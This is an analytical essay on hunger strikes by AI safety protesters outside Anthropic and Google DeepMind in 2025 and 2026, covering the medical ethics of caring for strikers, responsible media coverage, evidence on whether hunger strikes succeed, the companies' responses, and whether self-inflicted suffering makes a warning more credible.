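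The hardest decisions arise when a striker is no longer competent to make them. If the striker refused treatment earlier, while competent, informed and free from pressure, doctors should generally respect that refusal even if the striker will die. They may set it aside if circumstances have changed radically since the striker lost competence. This would seem to apply if a company granted a demand after the striker lost consciousness, because the reason for refusing food would be gone. In rare cases, doctors may also set a refusal aside if they think the striker refused under duress. If the striker left no instructions, doctors should act in the striker's best interests, considering their values and anything they said earlier.

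In 1981 several families authorised treatment for sons who had lost consciousness, and the prospect of more families doing so helped to end the strike. The Declaration, first adopted ten years later, would require a doctor to ask whether the son had validly refused that treatment beforehand. This rule is hard for a parent to accept, but without it a refusal would stop protecting strikers once they lost consciousness.

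The WMA holds that force-feeding a competent striker is never acceptable. Barilan (2017), in *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes*, contrasts this ban with a European Court of Human Rights ruling that force-feeding to save a prisoner's life is compatible with the state's duty to protect prisoners. Barilan suggests viewing hunger strikers as similar to enemy soldiers wounded in battle. On this view, doctors can care for a striker without taking the striker's side.

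Doctors are divided over force-feeding. The Medical Independent, an Irish newspaper for doctors, describes a Norwegian survey of more than 1,200 doctors. Only 42% said they would not force-feed a hunger striker, and 39% did not know what they would do. The European ruling is based on the state's responsibility for prisoners, so it gives little support for force-feeding someone who has been fasting on a pavement.

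### Care where no institution is in charge

Care for hunger strikers on a pavement or in a squatted building is mostly improvised, whereas a prison has a clinic, medical records and staff whose job is to look after them. Haselwarter and colleagues found that volunteers provided much of the care in the Belgian and German strikes, often out of sympathy with the strikers' cause. Strikers are more likely to trust a volunteer than a doctor sent by the city. But a volunteer may find it harder to tell a striker to stop, and may end up speaking for the protest at rallies or to the press.

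Doctors who work for prisons may feel torn between the patient and the employer. In public strikes, the group of strikers can also demand their loyalty. Haselwarter and colleagues describe a striker who wants to leave and secretly asks a doctor for food, while the group wants everyone to hold out and could bar the doctor from the camp for helping. The Declaration of Malta puts the individual patient first, so the doctor should help, but this principle doesn't resolve how to keep caring for the other strikers if the group bars the doctor.

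Strikers and officials may also try to use the doctor for their own purposes. Strikers may rely on an ambulance to get them out of the strike without openly asking for rescue. They may cite a medical report to show how close they are to dying, while officials cite the same report to justify removing them. In Germany, the authorities defended the eviction partly by citing what emergency staff and medical consultants had said about the strikers' condition. Many of the health workers in the two strikes found the experience extremely stressful or even traumatic.

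The AI strikes have been much smaller, so some of these problems hardly arise. Two people outside an office have no ringleaders and aren't fenced in. But nobody is clearly responsible for checking on them. Trazzi said that medics near DeepMind's office were willing to help quickly in an emergency. That was more than many protesters would have arranged, but it doesn't replace examining a striker regularly and asking in private whether they still want to go on.

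### "Delusional self-harm"

When someone posted about Reichstadter's fast on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, one commenter said it felt closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter reasoned that a hunger strike can work by attracting attention or by coercing its target. In the commenter's view, this one could not coerce Anthropic and would mainly attract attention from people who already agreed. The commenter also suspected a third purpose, to show loyalty to other radicals. Believing the strike would do little good and might encourage others to harm themselves for the same attention, the commenter voted the post down, reported it to the moderators and said the community should not make such behaviour visible.

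This argument treats a poor chance of success as a sign of delusion. But people who aren't ill often misjudge their chances, in lawsuits and restaurant openings as well as in protests. Some prominent AI researchers also share the fear behind the strike, so it is not a private fantasy. They may all be wrong, but a false belief is not necessarily a delusion.

The commenter also overlooks the political purpose of the act. *Self-harm in immigration detention* (Aitchison and Essex, 2024) draws on interviews with people held in Australia's offshore detention system and argues that detainees who harm themselves are often resisting their treatment, and that calling this merely "maladaptive" denies that they are political agents. Their self-harm can have an intrinsic purpose, serve a further end, or disrupt and coerce the authorities. An institution can easily lose sight of such purposes. In the files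 from Halle, a psychologist wrote that a 17-year-old jailed for illegally crossing the border had no friends and loafed at work, though the boy had said plainly that he wanted to move to West Germany.

Aitchison and Essex were writing about people with very little power, and Reichstadter was a free citizen with many other ways to object, so their argument doesn't establish that he was right to fast. It still shows that observers should ask what a striker is trying to do before deciding that something is wrong with them. Aitchison and Essex present this political reading as a supplement to medical care, so a striker can be a political agent and still need a doctor.

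Respect for a striker's choice can also be an excuse for indifference. The Medical Independent recounts the case of Sami Mbarka Ben Garci, a Tunisian held in an Italian prison on a rape charge, who went on hunger strike protesting his innocence. Doctors judged him competent, the authorities respected his refusal, and he died in 2009. Garasic and Foster, who wrote about the case, suspect that societies are quicker to respect the autonomy of people they regard as undesirable. An AI company that tells reporters a fast is the striker's own decision may be right, but it should still ask how the striker is doing.

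The commenter was right about imitation, since Trazzi's fast began within days of Reichstadter's. Asking moderators to review the post was therefore reasonable, but hiding it would have been a mistake, because in discussions like this one people who shared the strikers' fears begged them to look after themselves and questioned whether the fasts would work. A striker is more likely to listen to them than to a stranger who thinks the cause is absurd.

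### What organisers owe the people who follow

Reichstadter did not recruit Trazzi, though Trazzi said he would probably not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. Somebody who fasts in public is not responsible for every stranger who copies them. Trazzi's position was different. Hours before starting, he had said that one advantage of a fast at Anthropic was that it would probably lead to others elsewhere, and he told a critic that his own might do the same. If someone protests partly in the hope of attracting imitators, injuries to those imitators count among the protest's expected harms.

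Sheremet, who had joined Trazzi, kept fasting after Trazzi stopped. The public accounts don't suggest that anyone pressed him to. Still, when the person who began a protest has collapsed, the one who remains may feel that the protest now depends on them. The first striker can ease that pressure by saying openly, before anyone falls ill, that either of them may stop at any time and that the other will defend the decision.

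In 2017, 20 doctors at a children's hospital in Warsaw held a more carefully organised hunger strike. The Medical Independent reports that colleagues monitored the strikers and replaced anyone whose health caused concern with a healthy volunteer, so the protest could continue without any one person having to risk everything. But replacement exposes more people to some danger, and an organiser could use it to keep a pointless strike going indefinitely. Most AI protests also lack this level of medical support.

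An organiser without those resources can at least find a doctor who is independent of the campaign, and be honest about how unlikely a concession is. Organisers should also turn some volunteers away. People who are ill, very young or in despair may be the keenest to join, and a campaign that is short of strikers will be tempted to accept them. A donor who pays for somebody to travel to a fast has the same duties. Shadrach's appeal for help with visas and funding invited people to become donors of this kind.

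### Limits set in advance

Callender set his health limits while he was still well, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. But Ulysses had a crew who would not untie him, whereas a striker who both sets the limit and judges whether it has been reached can change it during the strike. A limit protects the striker much better if an independent doctor applies it.

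Parker's planned last day was easier for other people to check than a private health threshold. But a fixed date doesn't protect a striker who collapses early, a risk illustrated by Trazzi's fainting, so the two kinds of limit work best together.

Callender's remark that he could go 40 days or more partly undermined his limits. The shortest fatal fast in the 1981 strike lasted 46 days. A figure stated in public can also become a target, so that stopping on day 15 looks like falling short even if it is sensible. TechSpot adds that if Anthropic displayed the warning he wanted, he intended to take the same demand to OpenAI. If that meant a second fast, he might begin it before recovering from the first, so his limits would have to cover both.

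### Publicity without escalation

Suicides tend to rise after prominent coverage of a celebrity's suicide, so the World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out details of the method, avoid sensational or repeated stories and not present suicide as a solution to problems. Samaritans, a British helpline charity, gives similar advice and applies it to self-harm. A hunger strike is usually public and not a suicide attempt, so reporters can't simply follow rules written for private deaths. Readers need to know that the protest is happening and what the strikers demand, but they don't need details of the fasting regime that would let them copy it.

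Day counts need particular care. They make a fast easy to follow, but they also make it resemble a record attempt, in which each new striker has to last longer to be newsworthy. A photograph published with Pho's article shows a sign beside Callender on 30 November reading "Hunger strike day 8", and Ferreira's report was headlined with a threat to go "40+ days". Reporters can give the start date in the text and use the headline for the demand. Organisers can help by not displaying a count or comparing strikers' endurance.

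Strikers who stop should get as much attention as those who continue. If supporters celebrate only the longest fasts, the next volunteer learns that stopping early is a failure. An interview with someone who fainted, stopped on medical advice and went back to campaigning would set a better example. If a striker dies, reporters should cover the death without calling it a victory, even if the company concedes soon afterwards, because another desperate person may conclude that dying is an effective way to protest.

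Under both sets of guidance, journalists should also tell readers where to find help. Readers drawn to the idea of dying, for a cause or otherwise, can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

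## Do hunger strikes work, and what did these achieve?

The best-known figure suggests that hunger strikes usually work. Delmas reports that 75.5% of hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004 had positive outcomes. But the people who fasted outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 stopped without getting anything they had asked for.

### Where the 75.5% comes from

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) took its data from The New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, an archive of world news. It found that hunger strikes were typically small, brief and fairly successful against the state. Delmas adds that the data cover thousands of strikes, 31.9% of them in prison. Prison strikes succeeded 48.6% of the time, according to results Scanlan emailed to Delmas.

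If both rates describe the same set of strikes, about 88% of the strikes outside prison succeeded. Successful prison strikes made up about 15.5% of all strikes (48.6% of 31.9%), so the remaining 60 percentage points of success must have come from the 68.1% that took place elsewhere. The AI strikers were all outside prison, so the 88% rate would apply to them. It is hard to believe that nearly nine in ten public fasts get what they ask for, so a "positive outcome" probably meant something less than that.

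Delmas quotes the figure without saying what counted as a positive outcome, and the definition can determine whether a strike is recorded as a success. In 2013, California prisoners went on hunger strike against long-term solitary confinement. According to The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, a survey of that year's strikes, about 30,000 people joined at the outset, but only dozens were still fasting after forty days. They stopped in early September, when two state legislators promised to hold a hearing. The strike succeeded if a promised hearing counts as a positive outcome, but the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* gives it zero out of six points for achieving its demands.

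Even when hunger strikers win a demand, their success can be doubtful. Nadezhda Tolokonnikova of the Russian band Pussy Riot fasted that year over conditions in a penal colony. The government met one of her demands, a transfer, by sending her to a prison in Siberia. The Nation wrote that the move was probably meant to silence her.

### Correcting for the failures nobody reported

A dataset built from newspapers leaves out every strike that no newspaper covered. If editors find a concession more newsworthy than a striker who gives up and eats, the success rate will look too high.

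Suppose newspapers reported failures only a third as often as successes. Out of every 1,000 reported strikes, 755 succeeded and 245 failed. Multiplying the failures by three to correct for the underreporting gives 735. The success rate is then 755 out of 1,490, or about 51%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

| How often newspapers report failures, relative to successes | All strikes | In prison | Outside prison |
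|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 75.5% | 48.6% | 88% |
| Half as often | 61% | 32% | 79% |
| A third as often | 51% | 24% | 71% |
| A tenth as often | 24% | 9% | 43% |

The ratio of a third is only an assumption, and newspapers don't simply prefer successes. Biggs estimates in *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923* that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike in that period without dying. The six who died have had far more attention than all the others combined. Newspapers that cover only the deaths may well miss successes as well as failures, since in the vast majority of cases either the prisoner or the authorities backed down.

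Some threats of a hunger strike also succeed before anyone misses a meal, so they don't get reported in publications like The Economist. Delmas quotes Albert Woodfox, who spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana, as saying that just threatening a hunger strike could sometimes work. Still, the most common kind of unreported strike is probably one that somebody started and quietly abandoned, so the true success rate is more likely to be below 75.5% than above it.

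*Achieving justice by starvation*, a thesis that also uses strikes reported in the media, sorts them into four outcomes that are more specific than "positive": concession, surrender, death and forced end. Under that scheme, Reichstadter's 30-day strike outside Anthropic ended in surrender. So did Trazzi's fast, although "surrender" is a harsh word for stopping after fainting and following the advice of two doctors.

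### The size of the demand

We might learn little about the AI strikes even from a perfectly measured success rate, because it would average over very different demands. In 2013, twenty-two men held without charge in Yemen fasted to make prison officials carry out the cabinet's earlier decision to release nineteen of them. According to The Nation, Yemen let seventeen go. Kostas Sakkas, a Greek anarchist, had spent two and a half years in prison without a trial when he stopped eating. The government agreed to release him on bail more than a month later, two days after a doctor reported that he was in the "final stage" of life.

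Each government could concede by signing a document and govern much as before, but Anthropic could not have stopped building frontier AI without becoming a very different company. The average success rate of hunger strikes is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic would stop, just as the share of all lawsuits that succeed is a poor guide to whether a suit to dissolve Google would. The average is a better guide to whether Reichstadter would get an explanation or Trazzi a public statement, because those requests are closer in scale to what prisoners usually ask for.

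The targets also differ, since these strikes were aimed at companies rather than governments. Scanlan and colleagues describe success against the state. *Achieving justice by starvation* also concerns governments, and reports that coalition governments were more willing to make concessions and that strikers did slightly better in non-democracies. Companies don't have coalition partners to satisfy or prisoners to release.

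The danger to the strikers also matters. The Nation quotes Scanlan as saying that no target wants a martyr, and that "once a protest campaign reaches this level, concessions are typically won." The AI strikers of 2025 did not reach that point, and most did not intend to, which is why critics called the threat empty.

Evidence about other kinds of protest doesn't settle whether hunger strikes work. In an online discussion of Reichstadter's fast, one participant who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests was about 90% confident that such protests work, but very uncertain about hunger strikes, which seemed too different for that evidence to apply.

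### Two recent strikes with more behind them

The Prisoners for Palestine strike in Britain began on 2 November 2025. Eight prisoners took part at various times, all awaiting trial over alleged offences linked to Palestine Action, a direct-action group that the government had banned as a terrorist organisation. They demanded immediate bail, a fair trial, an end to the censorship of their communications, the lifting of the ban, and the closure of the British sites of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer.

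The main group ended its strike on 14 January 2026, by which time one woman had gone 73 days without food. The government had not granted bail, lifted the ban or closed Elbit's sites. The organisers still claimed a victory, because Elbit had reportedly just lost a British army training contract worth about £2 billion. The contract was not among the prisoners' demands. The competition for it had also started well before they stopped eating, so the timing alone doesn't show that they influenced the award.

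The British prisoners' hunger strike is a discouraging comparison for the AI strikers. The prisoners were in the state's custody, which usually gives a hunger striker leverage, and some came close to death, but they still did not get the government to shut down a company's operations.

A mass movement backed Sonam Wangchuk's 26-day hunger strike in India in July 2026. Its young demonstrators wanted the education minister to resign, and the minister was still in office when Wangchuk began eating again. The fast had not forced the resignation by then, but it had strengthened people who could keep pressing the demand without him. Scanlan and colleagues also emphasise how hunger strikes mobilise third parties.

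Wangchuk had done better with a smaller request. In October 2024 he ended a 16-day fast in Delhi after the home ministry agreed to resume talks about the future of Ladakh, his home region. Reichstadter also asked for a conversation, but he had no comparable movement behind him, so Anthropic could ignore him without worrying about how thousands of supporters would react.

### What the companies and their staff did

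Morgan reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the 2025 strikes. Callender was still fasting on 2 December 2026, so Anthropic had evidently not put up the warning that would have ended his strike. It is unclear whether anyone at City Hall responded to Reichstadter's second fast.

Employees were friendlier to the protest than their employers were. Trazzi wrote during it that people on the street had given him a lot of support, including staff of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. He later said that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. This was part of what he wanted, since his opening statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, had appealed to the company's employees as well as its managers.

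According to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, Callender also said that several Anthropic employees, and people he took to be connected to the investment firm a16z, had responded warmly when he spoke with them. The item is second-hand and not very reliable. It reports that Callender hoped to avoid fasting for more than 40 days to spare Anthropic bad publicity, whereas Ferreira quotes him using the bad publicity as a threat.

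These accounts all come from the strikers, and it is easy to express sympathy to someone on hunger strike. Better evidence would be an employee who raised the demand with management, moved to other work or resigned, and said that the fast was the reason. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, did resign in early 2026, with an open letter warning that "the world is in peril." But in the passage Morgan quotes, Sharma attributes the peril to a series of connected crises, including bioweapons as well as AI, and doesn't mention a hunger strike.

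### Coverage, recruits and later protests

Press coverage is the easiest result to attribute to the strikes, because the articles were about the fasts. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the 2025 strikes, and Trazzi says The Telegraph and Sky News did too. Without the fast, a man with a chalkboard would probably not have held their interest for long. Technology publications and the local press reported on Callender's strike within its first ten days.

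Editors also controlled how they presented the strikers, and some of the coverage omitted or changed parts of the strikers' message. At least one summary left out the condition on Trazzi's demand, and InternetUA presented Callender's threat as a courtesy.

The best-documented effect on other activists is that Reichstadter's fast led to Trazzi's, by Trazzi's account, and that Sheremet then joined Trazzi. Reichstadter told Morgan some months later that his work was "not necessarily about reaching everybody" but about finding a workable coalition of people willing to push back. By that standard, gaining two more strikers within about a week was a promising start.

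The protest did not grow much after that, though this is good news for anyone worried about imitation. Six people are known to have fasted in the fifteen months from September 2025, and there is no sign that Callender took up the idea because of Reichstadter. Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

Larger protests followed. Morgan describes plans for a march to OpenAI's London offices in February 2026, billed as Britain's first against AI. About two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a big technology conference in San Francisco, on its last day, 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI in San Francisco as part of a nationwide protest calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and for action by Congress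 (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*). On 19 November, AI researchers and local people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters because the company was going public that day (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

The hunger strikes may have encouraged some people to join these protests. But the protests also had other obvious triggers, such as a conference and a share offering, and activists had already demonstrated at OpenAI in February 2025, seven months before the hunger strikes began. The slogan "Stop the AI Race" resembles both Reichstadter's chalkboard and the title of Trazzi's film, but it also describes what most of these campaigners want. Organisers could provide better evidence by asking people at a rally how they first got involved.

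### Samin's doubts and Trazzi's forecast

During the 2025 strikes, Trazzi had a public argument about whether they would do any good. Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' worry about advanced AI, wrote that a hunger strike can be incredibly powerful if it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. Samin thought the AI strikes fell short because no company would grant such demands to a few outsiders. He also accused the strikers of "vibe-protesting", meaning that they felt powerless and had chosen something that felt like action. He begged them not to risk their lives.

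Trazzi answered that this mostly applied to Reichstadter. He said he was asking Hassabis for something consistent with Hassabis's past statements, and he thought the company might well agree. He had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours. He believed the London strike was doing net good and having the effect he intended, and he offered to discuss it again at the end of the year.

Samin conceded that Reichstadter had been his main target. But he said the other major companies were very unlikely to agree to a halt unless the American government told them to, so a pledge that depended on their agreement would help only by making DeepMind's position public. He suggested asking the companies to call for government action instead. Someone else replied that this condition made the demand clever, because DeepMind could accept it and give up almost nothing, while campaigners for a pause would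 get a major publicity win.

Samin's suggestion is a good one because a government can bind companies that would never agree among themselves. The advantage of Trazzi's demand was that Hassabis could meet it in one sentence, without first working out a policy for the United States and China. Neither man could know in advance whether Hassabis would do so.

Samin and Trazzi tried to make their disagreement checkable. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if an interview with a good message went viral in the United States, and he invited Trazzi to post predictions. Another participant arranged to remind them both on 20 December. In January 2026 Trazzi presented his documentary as his best follow-up to their exchange, pointing to the press coverage and the support inside DeepMind.

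That doesn't settle who was right, because a protester's documentary about his own protest will naturally include what went well. "Net positive" also has no agreed meaning here. Trazzi could count every interview as a benefit, while Samin could ask what the same weeks of work would have achieved without the fainting. A specific prediction would have been a much better test. If Trazzi had predicted, say, that Hassabis would publicly answer the question about a conditional pause within six months, he could reasonably have claimed to have won, given what happened.

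### Hassabis at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. He replied, "I think so." New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

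Hassabis's answer delighted supporters of a pause and was close to what Trazzi had asked for four months earlier. But Trazzi wanted him to state that DeepMind will halt development if the other major companies agree to, and Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause. He then made the condition harder to meet, saying a pause would be no use "unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. Wright observed that this was easy to say because nobody expected all the other companies to be willing any time soon.

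Hassabis had held much of this view for years, so the strikers can't take full credit for it. He said he hadn't signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and a pause might even have made things worse. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), published almost seven months before Trazzi's fast, he said that cooperation on AI "has to be international." He was warmer towards a pause at Davos than when he explained why he hadn't signed, but his condition that other countries take part wasn't new.

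A calculation with invented numbers shows how much his earlier statements matter. Suppose that, before Davos, a reader thought there was a 5% chance that the strike had influenced Hassabis. The reader also thought he was 80% likely to say something like this by January if it had, and 50% likely if it hadn't, because he already held similar views and interviewers like to ask about pausing. After hearing his answer, the reader should raise the 5% only to about 8% (0.04 divided by 0.515). If Hassabis had always rejected any kind of pause, so that the chance of his saying this without the strike's influence was only 5%, the same answer would have raised the figure to about 46%.

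If Chang said that the strike had prompted her question, the protest would deserve some credit for the exchange, though not necessarily for the answer. A DeepMind employee's account of a meeting about how to respond to the protesters could also be evidence that the strike had an effect. No such account has come out, and without one it would be a mistake to treat Davos as a delayed concession.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that other AI leaders at Davos also said it would probably be better if they all slowed down. It seems likelier that they were responding to the same rapid progress in AI and competitors than to the protests.

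Hassabis's later proposals didn't bring DeepMind much closer to the pledge. In July 2026, he proposed a body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and might later have to pass the tests before deploying a model in the United States. The tests could delay a release but would not require anyone to stop development.

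### Anthropic's delay during Callender's strike

Anthropic discussed pausing in June 2026, about eight months after Reichstadter's fast outside its office. TechSpot reports that the company said that month that its Claude models could already run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, although people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. If Anthropic believes this, it has a strong reason to consider pausing even without a hunger strike.

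The timing in November was far more notable. On the 30th, the eighth day of Callender's strike, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. From the dates alone, someone might conclude that the strike caused the delay.

Amodei said the decision was instead meant to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted it. The protest could still have had some influence, since companies don't always give all their reasons. But a decision to reschedule such an expensive project probably takes longer than a week, and there is no evidence that Callender affected it.

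The strike might even have made the announcement harder to make. A company worried about encouraging more hunger strikes might wait until the striker had gone home, so that it didn't appear to be giving in. There is no evidence for this either, but it shows why the order of events is a poor guide to their causes.

The delay was also much smaller than the halt Callender had asked for, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Callender was still outside two days after the announcement.

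## Does suffering make the warning more credible?

Callender's hunger is good evidence that he was truly afraid of recursive self-improvement, but very weak evidence that it is dangerous. Somebody who walked past him and his sign in November 2026 might still have come away more convinced of both, because people tend to believe someone who is plainly in earnest.

### How hunger shows that someone means it

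Anyone can say that AI terrifies them, including someone who wants followers or donations. A *costly signal* is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. The sacrifice has to deter insincere people more than sincere ones, so an act that both would do equally readily isn't evidence of sincerity, however unpleasant it is.

Lai argues that civil disobedience persuades because it is a reliable signal, and that it is reliable because protesters suffer for it, mainly through punishment by the state. The authorities can therefore weaken the signal by removing the punishment. In 1962 Martin Luther King chose 45 days in jail in Albany, Georgia, over a $178 fine, and the mayor secretly arranged for the fine to be paid, which infuriated King. A company can't do this to hunger strikers, who impose the hardship on themselves and can refuse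 any food it offers.

Biggs (2014), in *When Costs are Benefits*, uses the Albany story to illustrate what he calls communicative suffering. Protesters seek out harm or hardship that falls only on themselves, and it is an essential part of their message. Workers in an ordinary strike would gladly let a rich sympathiser replace their wages, but a hunger striker who accepted food from one would end the protest.

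Biggs distinguishes two messages that suffering can convey, *voluntary sacrifice*, in which people choose to suffer for a cause, and *unequal harm*, in which someone powerful hurts a person who doesn't hit back. Indian protesters conveyed both at the Dharasana salt works in 1930, when they walked toward the police and did not resist being clubbed. An American reporter's account ran in more than 1,300 newspapers and caused a sensation in the United States.

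The AI strikers can convey only the first message, because nobody at Anthropic or DeepMind is hitting them. On Biggs's account, sacrifice can still show that protesters are committed and brave, and make sympathisers feel they owe the cause something. But the anger and shame that helped Gandhi and King depended on the public seeing others harm the protesters.

A striker who gains personally from a fast also sends a weaker signal. Biggs explains that an opportunist will take part only if the expected rewards outweigh the hardship. Shadrach openly wanted attention for his YouTube channel, which gives a sceptic some reason for doubt, although nearly two weeks without food is a lot to endure for more subscribers.

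### Fear of a danger and evidence of it

Suffering is sometimes evidence that a protester's claim is true. In the American South before 1960, many shops sold goods to black customers but would not serve them a meal. White northerners heard arguments about discrimination and about shopkeepers' rights, but Biggs points out that they could not learn from speeches how much the exclusion hurt. Nobody knew better than black protesters what segregation was like, so their willingness to accept assault and jail to end it was credible evidence of the harm. A prisoner who starves to get out of solitary confinement likewise gives the public evidence of how bad it is.

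Callender has no comparable knowledge of what a future AI model will do. His fast shows how much he fears it, but people can be very afraid of things that never happen.

In his 2009 work on credibility-enhancing displays, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people who learn from others look for actions that would be foolish unless the speaker believed what they were saying. Someone who says a strange mushroom is safe and then eats it is much more convincing than someone who only says it is safe. Onlookers also learn something about the mushroom itself by seeing whether the eater falls ill. A hunger strike doesn't test anything about AI, because the striker would be just as hungry if recursive self-improvement turned out to be harmless.

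Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. It multiplies the odds you gave a claim beforehand by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passer-by thinks half of AI campaigners are sincere. Suppose also that 9 in 1,000 sincere campaigners would go on hunger strike, but only 1 in 1,000 insincere ones would. Nine in ten hunger strikers would then be sincere, so meeting one should raise the passer-by's belief in that person's sincerity from 50% to 90%.

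Suppose the same passer-by thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. A real danger would probably alarm a few more people than an imaginary one, so assume a hunger strike is 1.1 times as likely if the danger is real. The odds then go from 5:95 to 5.5:95, and the passer-by should now put the chance at about 5.5%.

More strikers add little evidence. Six would raise a 5% estimate to about 8.5% if each had come to fear AI independently, but Trazzi fasted in support of Reichstadter, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi, so the increase should be smaller. A hunger strike could also lower the estimate. Someone who expects sensible people to write papers and muddled people to starve themselves might use a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and a single striker would then lower their estimate from 5% to 4.5%.

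A hunger strike would be stronger evidence if the striker were a researcher who had studied an unreleased model and was protesting over it. A likelihood ratio of 3 might then be reasonable, which would raise a probability of 5% to nearly 14%. Most of that increase would come from what the researcher had seen, which a detailed report might convey without the fast.

Sincerity can still have an indirect effect. A passer-by who had assumed that talk of extinction was marketing might see that Callender means it, then go home and read the argument for worrying. Whether they changed their mind would then depend on the argument, which they might find unconvincing. If they could be sure beforehand that reading it would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction to 10%, they should already have raised it. Drawing attention to the argument therefore helps the strikers only if the argument is good.

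### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested how people react to many kinds of protest, though mostly to blockades and vandalism. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), the best-known work, reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, with plans recorded in advance. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, puts the total at 3,399 participants. The movements included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns, and the tactics included blocking highways and damaging property. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. They tended to see those tactics as immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

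Feinberg and colleagues counted a protest as extreme if people perceived it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. A man on hunger strike in a folding chair doesn't harm others or cause much disruption, so their results don't show that the public would turn against him. He would be more likely to lose support if onlookers thought it immoral to harm oneself or believed he was bullying the company.

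The design also leaves out one of the main reasons for extreme protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in these experiments learns about the protest, whereas in real life most people never hear about a quiet one. Suppose 1,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 4 in every 100, or 40 people. If 10,000 hear about a hunger strike and it wins over only 1 in every 100, it gains 100 supporters. A larger audience helps only if the average viewer becomes at least slightly more favourable. If the strike instead puts off a net 1 in every 100, it loses 100 supporters with an audience of 10,000, compared with 10 with an audience of 1,000.

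Later studies also find that people object to disruption. *An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics* randomly assigned 13,301 Australians to consider peaceful marches, disrupted traffic or violent clashes with police. They were more likely to oppose the disruptive and violent protests than the peaceful marches, whether the cause was the environment or opposition to lockdowns. *New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which 380 Americans rated the appropriateness of 16 tactics and 16 targets. Boycotts, marches and sit-ins scored well, as did protests aimed at fossil fuel companies and their chief executives. People who think AI companies are creating a danger may also accept a protest at a company's entrance. But when the researchers showed 391 other people messages about more and less appropriate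 protests, they found no significant difference in support for the climate movement, though they considered the study too small to settle the question.

In *Protests and persuasion*, the most relevant experiment, Croco, Cunningham and Vincent (2023) asked American adults about activist groups using nonviolent tactics: hunger strikes, occupations, blockades or deliberate arrests. Every tactic lowered approval of a politically neutral group, but three of the four made people more likely to say that the group should get media attention or an invitation to a congressional hearing. The abstract doesn't identify the exception, so it may be hunger strikes.

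Even so, the result suggests that people can dislike protesters and still think someone should hear them out. That would suit Reichstadter, who wanted an explanation more than admiration. It fits less well with Callender's hope of embarrassing Anthropic, which depends on the public taking his side. When Croco and colleagues gave the groups a party label, people disapproved of groups from the other party whatever tactic they used. The AI strikers could therefore lose half their audience if the public saw their cause as partisan.

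All of these studies measured support, approval or a right to be heard, which are different from believing a warning. A person may admire Callender's courage and still think he is wrong about AI, or find him irritating and start to worry that he is right.

### Looking like cranks

Critics sympathetic to the strikers' fears worry that hunger strikes make those fears look ridiculous. In the online discussions of 2025, one argued that campaigners should not simply seek attention for AI risk, because the public also pays attention to "lunatics, and crackpots". The critic wanted them to emphasize what sets them apart from such people, which is that their arguments hold up and their predictions come true.

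The protesters already have opponents who would like the public to see them as cranks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have labelled the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of holding back American progress. A photograph of someone starving themselves because they fear the end of the world could help these groups reinforce that image.

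Biggs's work suggests that a fast mostly strengthens what observers already think. People recognise a sacrifice more readily if they identify with the protester or consider the cause legitimate. Those who do neither may say that a hunger striker is secretly eating. Even a death may not convince them, since they can call the protester deranged or the dupe of an organisation. Suffering would probably not have persuaded the white woman in Selma, Alabama, who wrote to the president in 1965 that black leaders had bombed their own homes and churches to blame white southerners.

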